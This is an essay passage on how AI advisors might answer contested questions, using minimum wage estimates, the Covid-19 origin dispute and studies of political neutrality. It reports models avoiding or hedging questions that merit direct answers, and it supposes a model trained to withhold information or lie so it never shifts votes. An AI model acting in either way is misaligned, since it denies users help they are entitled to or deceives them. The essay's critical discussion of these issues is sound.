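Suppose a user asks whether the United States should raise its federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office, which analyzes proposed laws for Congress, estimated the effects of raising it from $7.25 to $15 by 2025. About 17 million workers who would otherwise earn less than $15 stood to gain, and 900,000 people would rise out of poverty. The increase would also eliminate some 1.4 million jobs, with a two-in-three chance that the loss would be between about zero and 2.7 million. Wages have risen since then, so an advisor answering today would need newer figures, but these illustrate the method.

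After giving the estimates, the advisor could say that someone who cares most about the pay of low-wage workers as a group has good reason to support the rise, while someone who cares most about people who would struggle to find another job has reason to prefer a smaller or slower one. It could add that the estimates imply about twelve raises for each job lost, so a person who thinks losing a job is worse than missing twelve raises should oppose the policy. This comparison is crude, because raises differ in size and some people find new work quickly, but it helps the user weigh the policy in a way that "supporters stress pay and opponents stress jobs" doesn't.

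The separation is never complete, however. The same report could support any of these sentences:

- The policy would eliminate 1.4 million jobs.
- It would reduce employment by 0.9%.
- A dozen workers would get a raise for each one who lost a job.
- Workers would receive $333 billion more in total over a decade, even after subtracting the pay of those who lost their jobs.

A reader who sees only the first sentence will probably think worse of the policy than one who sees only the last. Whoever picks the sentence has already judged what matters. After reading Gemini's answer on the minimum wage, one participant in Stray and colleagues' experiment wrote, "I didn't think of it that way before. It can hurt people as well." The answer may have been accurate and still have influenced that person through its choice of facts.

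Stray and colleagues argue that facts and values are also entangled in other ways. People's values affect which sources they trust, and learning what a policy does can change what they want from it. On abortion, even the choice of noun can favor a side, since "fetus" and "unborn child" refer to the same thing but suggest different conclusions. An advisor can reduce the influence of these choices by giving the same estimate in two forms and including the facts each side considers most important. Asking both sides which facts an answer should include would be a good use of equal approval.

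Conditional answers are also inappropriate when one of the values doesn't deserve consideration. For example, an advisor shouldn't say that slavery makes sense for people who care most about cheap labour. Hand's criterion handles this case better than a strict division between facts and values because it lets an advisor take a side on a moral question, as does OpenAI's rule on fundamental rights.

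A cautious model can present several sides even on questions where its developer would probably want a verdict. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, asked several models questions based on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and used GPT-4o to classify the replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 69% of the questions and avoided another 17%, while GPT-4o answered 65% directly. These are 2024 models, and human checkers agreed with the classifications only 75% of the time.

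### When experts close a question too early

The best argument against dropping a side is that the experts may be wrong, or may announce a consensus before the evidence supports one. Hall, who helped run the study in which Americans rated 24 models, told Stanford GSB that "things we think are facts today may not be facts tomorrow". The origin of Covid-19 is a recent example.

In February 2020 *The Lancet* published a statement in which 27 scientists condemned what they called conspiracy theories that the virus did not have a natural origin. A month later, five scientists led by Kristian Andersen wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not find any laboratory-based scenario plausible. Many journalists treated the matter as closed. In February 2021 Facebook announced that it would remove claims that the virus was man-made.

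In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that a laboratory accident and natural spread from animals were both still viable explanations, and Facebook dropped its ban the same month. In June, *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure from Peter Daszak, who had organised the 2020 statement. His organisation had funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory under suspicion. Private messages that became public in 2023 showed that Andersen and his co-authors had been less certain in early 2020 than their paper suggested. They say they changed their minds as evidence came in.

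None of this shows that the virus came from a laboratory, and later studies strengthened the case for a natural origin. In 2022 Worobey and colleagues found that the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live animals, even among patients with no known connection to it. In 2024 Crits-Christoph and colleagues reported genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in samples from the part of the market where investigators had found the virus. Critics reply that doctors may have found more cases near the market because they looked harder there.

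American intelligence agencies remain split on the origin of Covid-19. By January 2025 the FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA leaned towards a laboratory origin, the FBI with moderate confidence and the other two with low confidence. Several other agencies leaned towards a natural origin, also with low confidence. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the information needed to investigate one.

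An AI advisor that followed expert consensus in March 2020 would have told its users that the question of the virus's origin was settled. Goldman's tests would have given it reasons for caution. The organiser of the *Lancet* statement had an interest in the answer, and 27 signatures on one text are not 27 independent investigations. The evidence was also thin. Scientists had the virus's genome and a few weeks of data, and nobody outside China had examined the laboratory's records. By contrast, researchers in several countries spent years on studies that could have found a link between vaccines and autism, and they found none. Before an advisor calls a question settled, it should check whether anyone has looked where contrary evidence would be.

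An advisor can mention an explanation and say that it is unlikely, so the episode doesn't show that the two explanations deserved equal time. In a 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 168 experts gave a natural origin a 77% chance on average and a research accident 21%. Some experts probably declined to take part, but reporting these estimates still gives the user much more information than saying "some scientists suspect the market and others the laboratory".

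The Brier score is one way to compare these mistakes. If the true chance of a laboratory origin was 20%, a reader who took it to be 50% added 0.3² = 0.09 to their expected error, and one who took it to be zero added only 0.2² = 0.04. On that measure, equal time would have misled people more than the dismissal did. But the score covers a single moment, and no later evidence can raise a belief of exactly zero. A reader who started at 5% should move to about 34% after a finding that is ten times as likely if the virus came from a laboratory as if it didn't. An advisor that includes unlikely explanations, with honest estimates of their probability, can revise its answer later without having to admit that it hid something.

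### Who has the right to decide

Defenders of both-sides answers often appeal to autonomy, the idea that people should make up their own minds. The argument is strong on abortion, where a user who knows the relevant facts can weigh them as well as any company can. It is much weaker where the user would have to judge the evidence. The philosopher Maughn Gregory wants teachers to focus on teaching students how to reason and let them reach their own conclusions. Tillson replies that nobody can check the evidence in every field, and that if a classroom discussion casts doubt on special relativity, the most likely explanation is that the students haven't understood it. A parent can't rerun thirty studies of vaccines. If an AI advisor gives them the arguments and tells them to choose, they will have less control over their child's health than if it had told them what the studies found.

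Autonomy also doesn't require an assistant to have no influence. Stray describes how a developer could train a model until talking with it no longer changed how anyone intended to vote. Such a model would learn to withhold important information, or even lie, whenever the truth might change someone's mind. If a user changes their vote after talking with an assistant, that doesn't prove the assistant was biased, because the user may have heard a good argument. The assistant should be judged on whether it persuaded them fairly.

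A harder objection is that nobody elected AI companies to rule on public disputes. Some political philosophers, called public reason liberals, have a similar concern about state schools. *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* (Tillson, 2023) explains that they would restrict what schools teach as true to a range that politically reasonable citizens can accept. Tillson replies that this restriction either has absurd consequences or undermines itself. For example, if many otherwise reasonable citizens reject evolution, schools would have to stop teaching it as true. But if rejecting evolution makes those citizens unreasonable, the rule depends on the evidence after all.

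The objection also applies to companies that stay neutral, since deciding to give a claim equal time is also a judgment about it. Fisher and colleagues go further and argue that political neutrality is impossible. They point out that training data has biases, that moderate views are political too, and that taking no position tends to help whichever side is already stronger. They add that nobody can fully verify neutral intentions and that the consequences of an answer are hard to predict.

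Some of these points are weaker than they seem. Experiments can measure how an answer changes people's opinions, though they can't establish which change is neutral, since better arguments ought to persuade. Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality is a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it rather than concluding that developers should give up.

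| Approximation | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | The user gets no help |
| Avoidance | It offers related facts but no direct answer | It may confuse the user, and the chosen fact can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Answers get long, and weak views can look strong |
| Output transparency | It labels a biased answer as biased | The label doesn't stop the answer from influencing people |
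| Uniform neutrality | It treats every user and similar topics alike | It can't adapt to what a user needs |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own leanings | It reinforces what people already think |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many models with different leanings compete | Users get contradictory answers, and some models may be unsafe |

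Fisher and colleagues also sketch a decision tree for choosing among the methods that apply to single answers. It works for simple questions that need a plain answer, such as where to vote, but they concede that "Is climate change caused by human activity?" is a difficult case. The evidence on that question is clear, so it is hard to classify only if the step for whether a topic is political comes before the step for whether researchers know the answer.

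Governments could decide instead, but the American record isn't encouraging. For almost 40 years from 1949, the Fairness Doctrine required US broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, on the grounds that there were too few frequencies to leave the matter to the market. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, many people believe that it led broadcasters to avoid controversial subjects altogether. AI companies under a similar duty might find that refusing to answer is the safest way to comply. Fisher and colleagues add that such rules could violate American companies' right to free speech. Users could also vote on how an assistant should answer, but the majority may be wrong or unfair to a minority.

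Competition offers some protection, because a user who distrusts one assistant can try another. But Fisher and colleagues note that most current models lean the same way politically. Companies will keep making most of these decisions, at least for now, so outsiders need a way to catch their mistakes. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would show a model's leanings on different kinds of issues and where those leanings might come from.

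A developer could similarly publish a list of the disputed claims it treats as settled, with the evidence for each, the date of the last review, any conflicts of interest among the experts it relied on, and the findings that would reopen the question. The entry for vaccines and autism would cite decades of research in several countries. An honest entry for the origin of Covid-19 in March 2020 would have cited a genome, a few weeks of data and a statement whose organiser had funded the laboratory in question, and readers could have seen that the claim didn't belong on the list.
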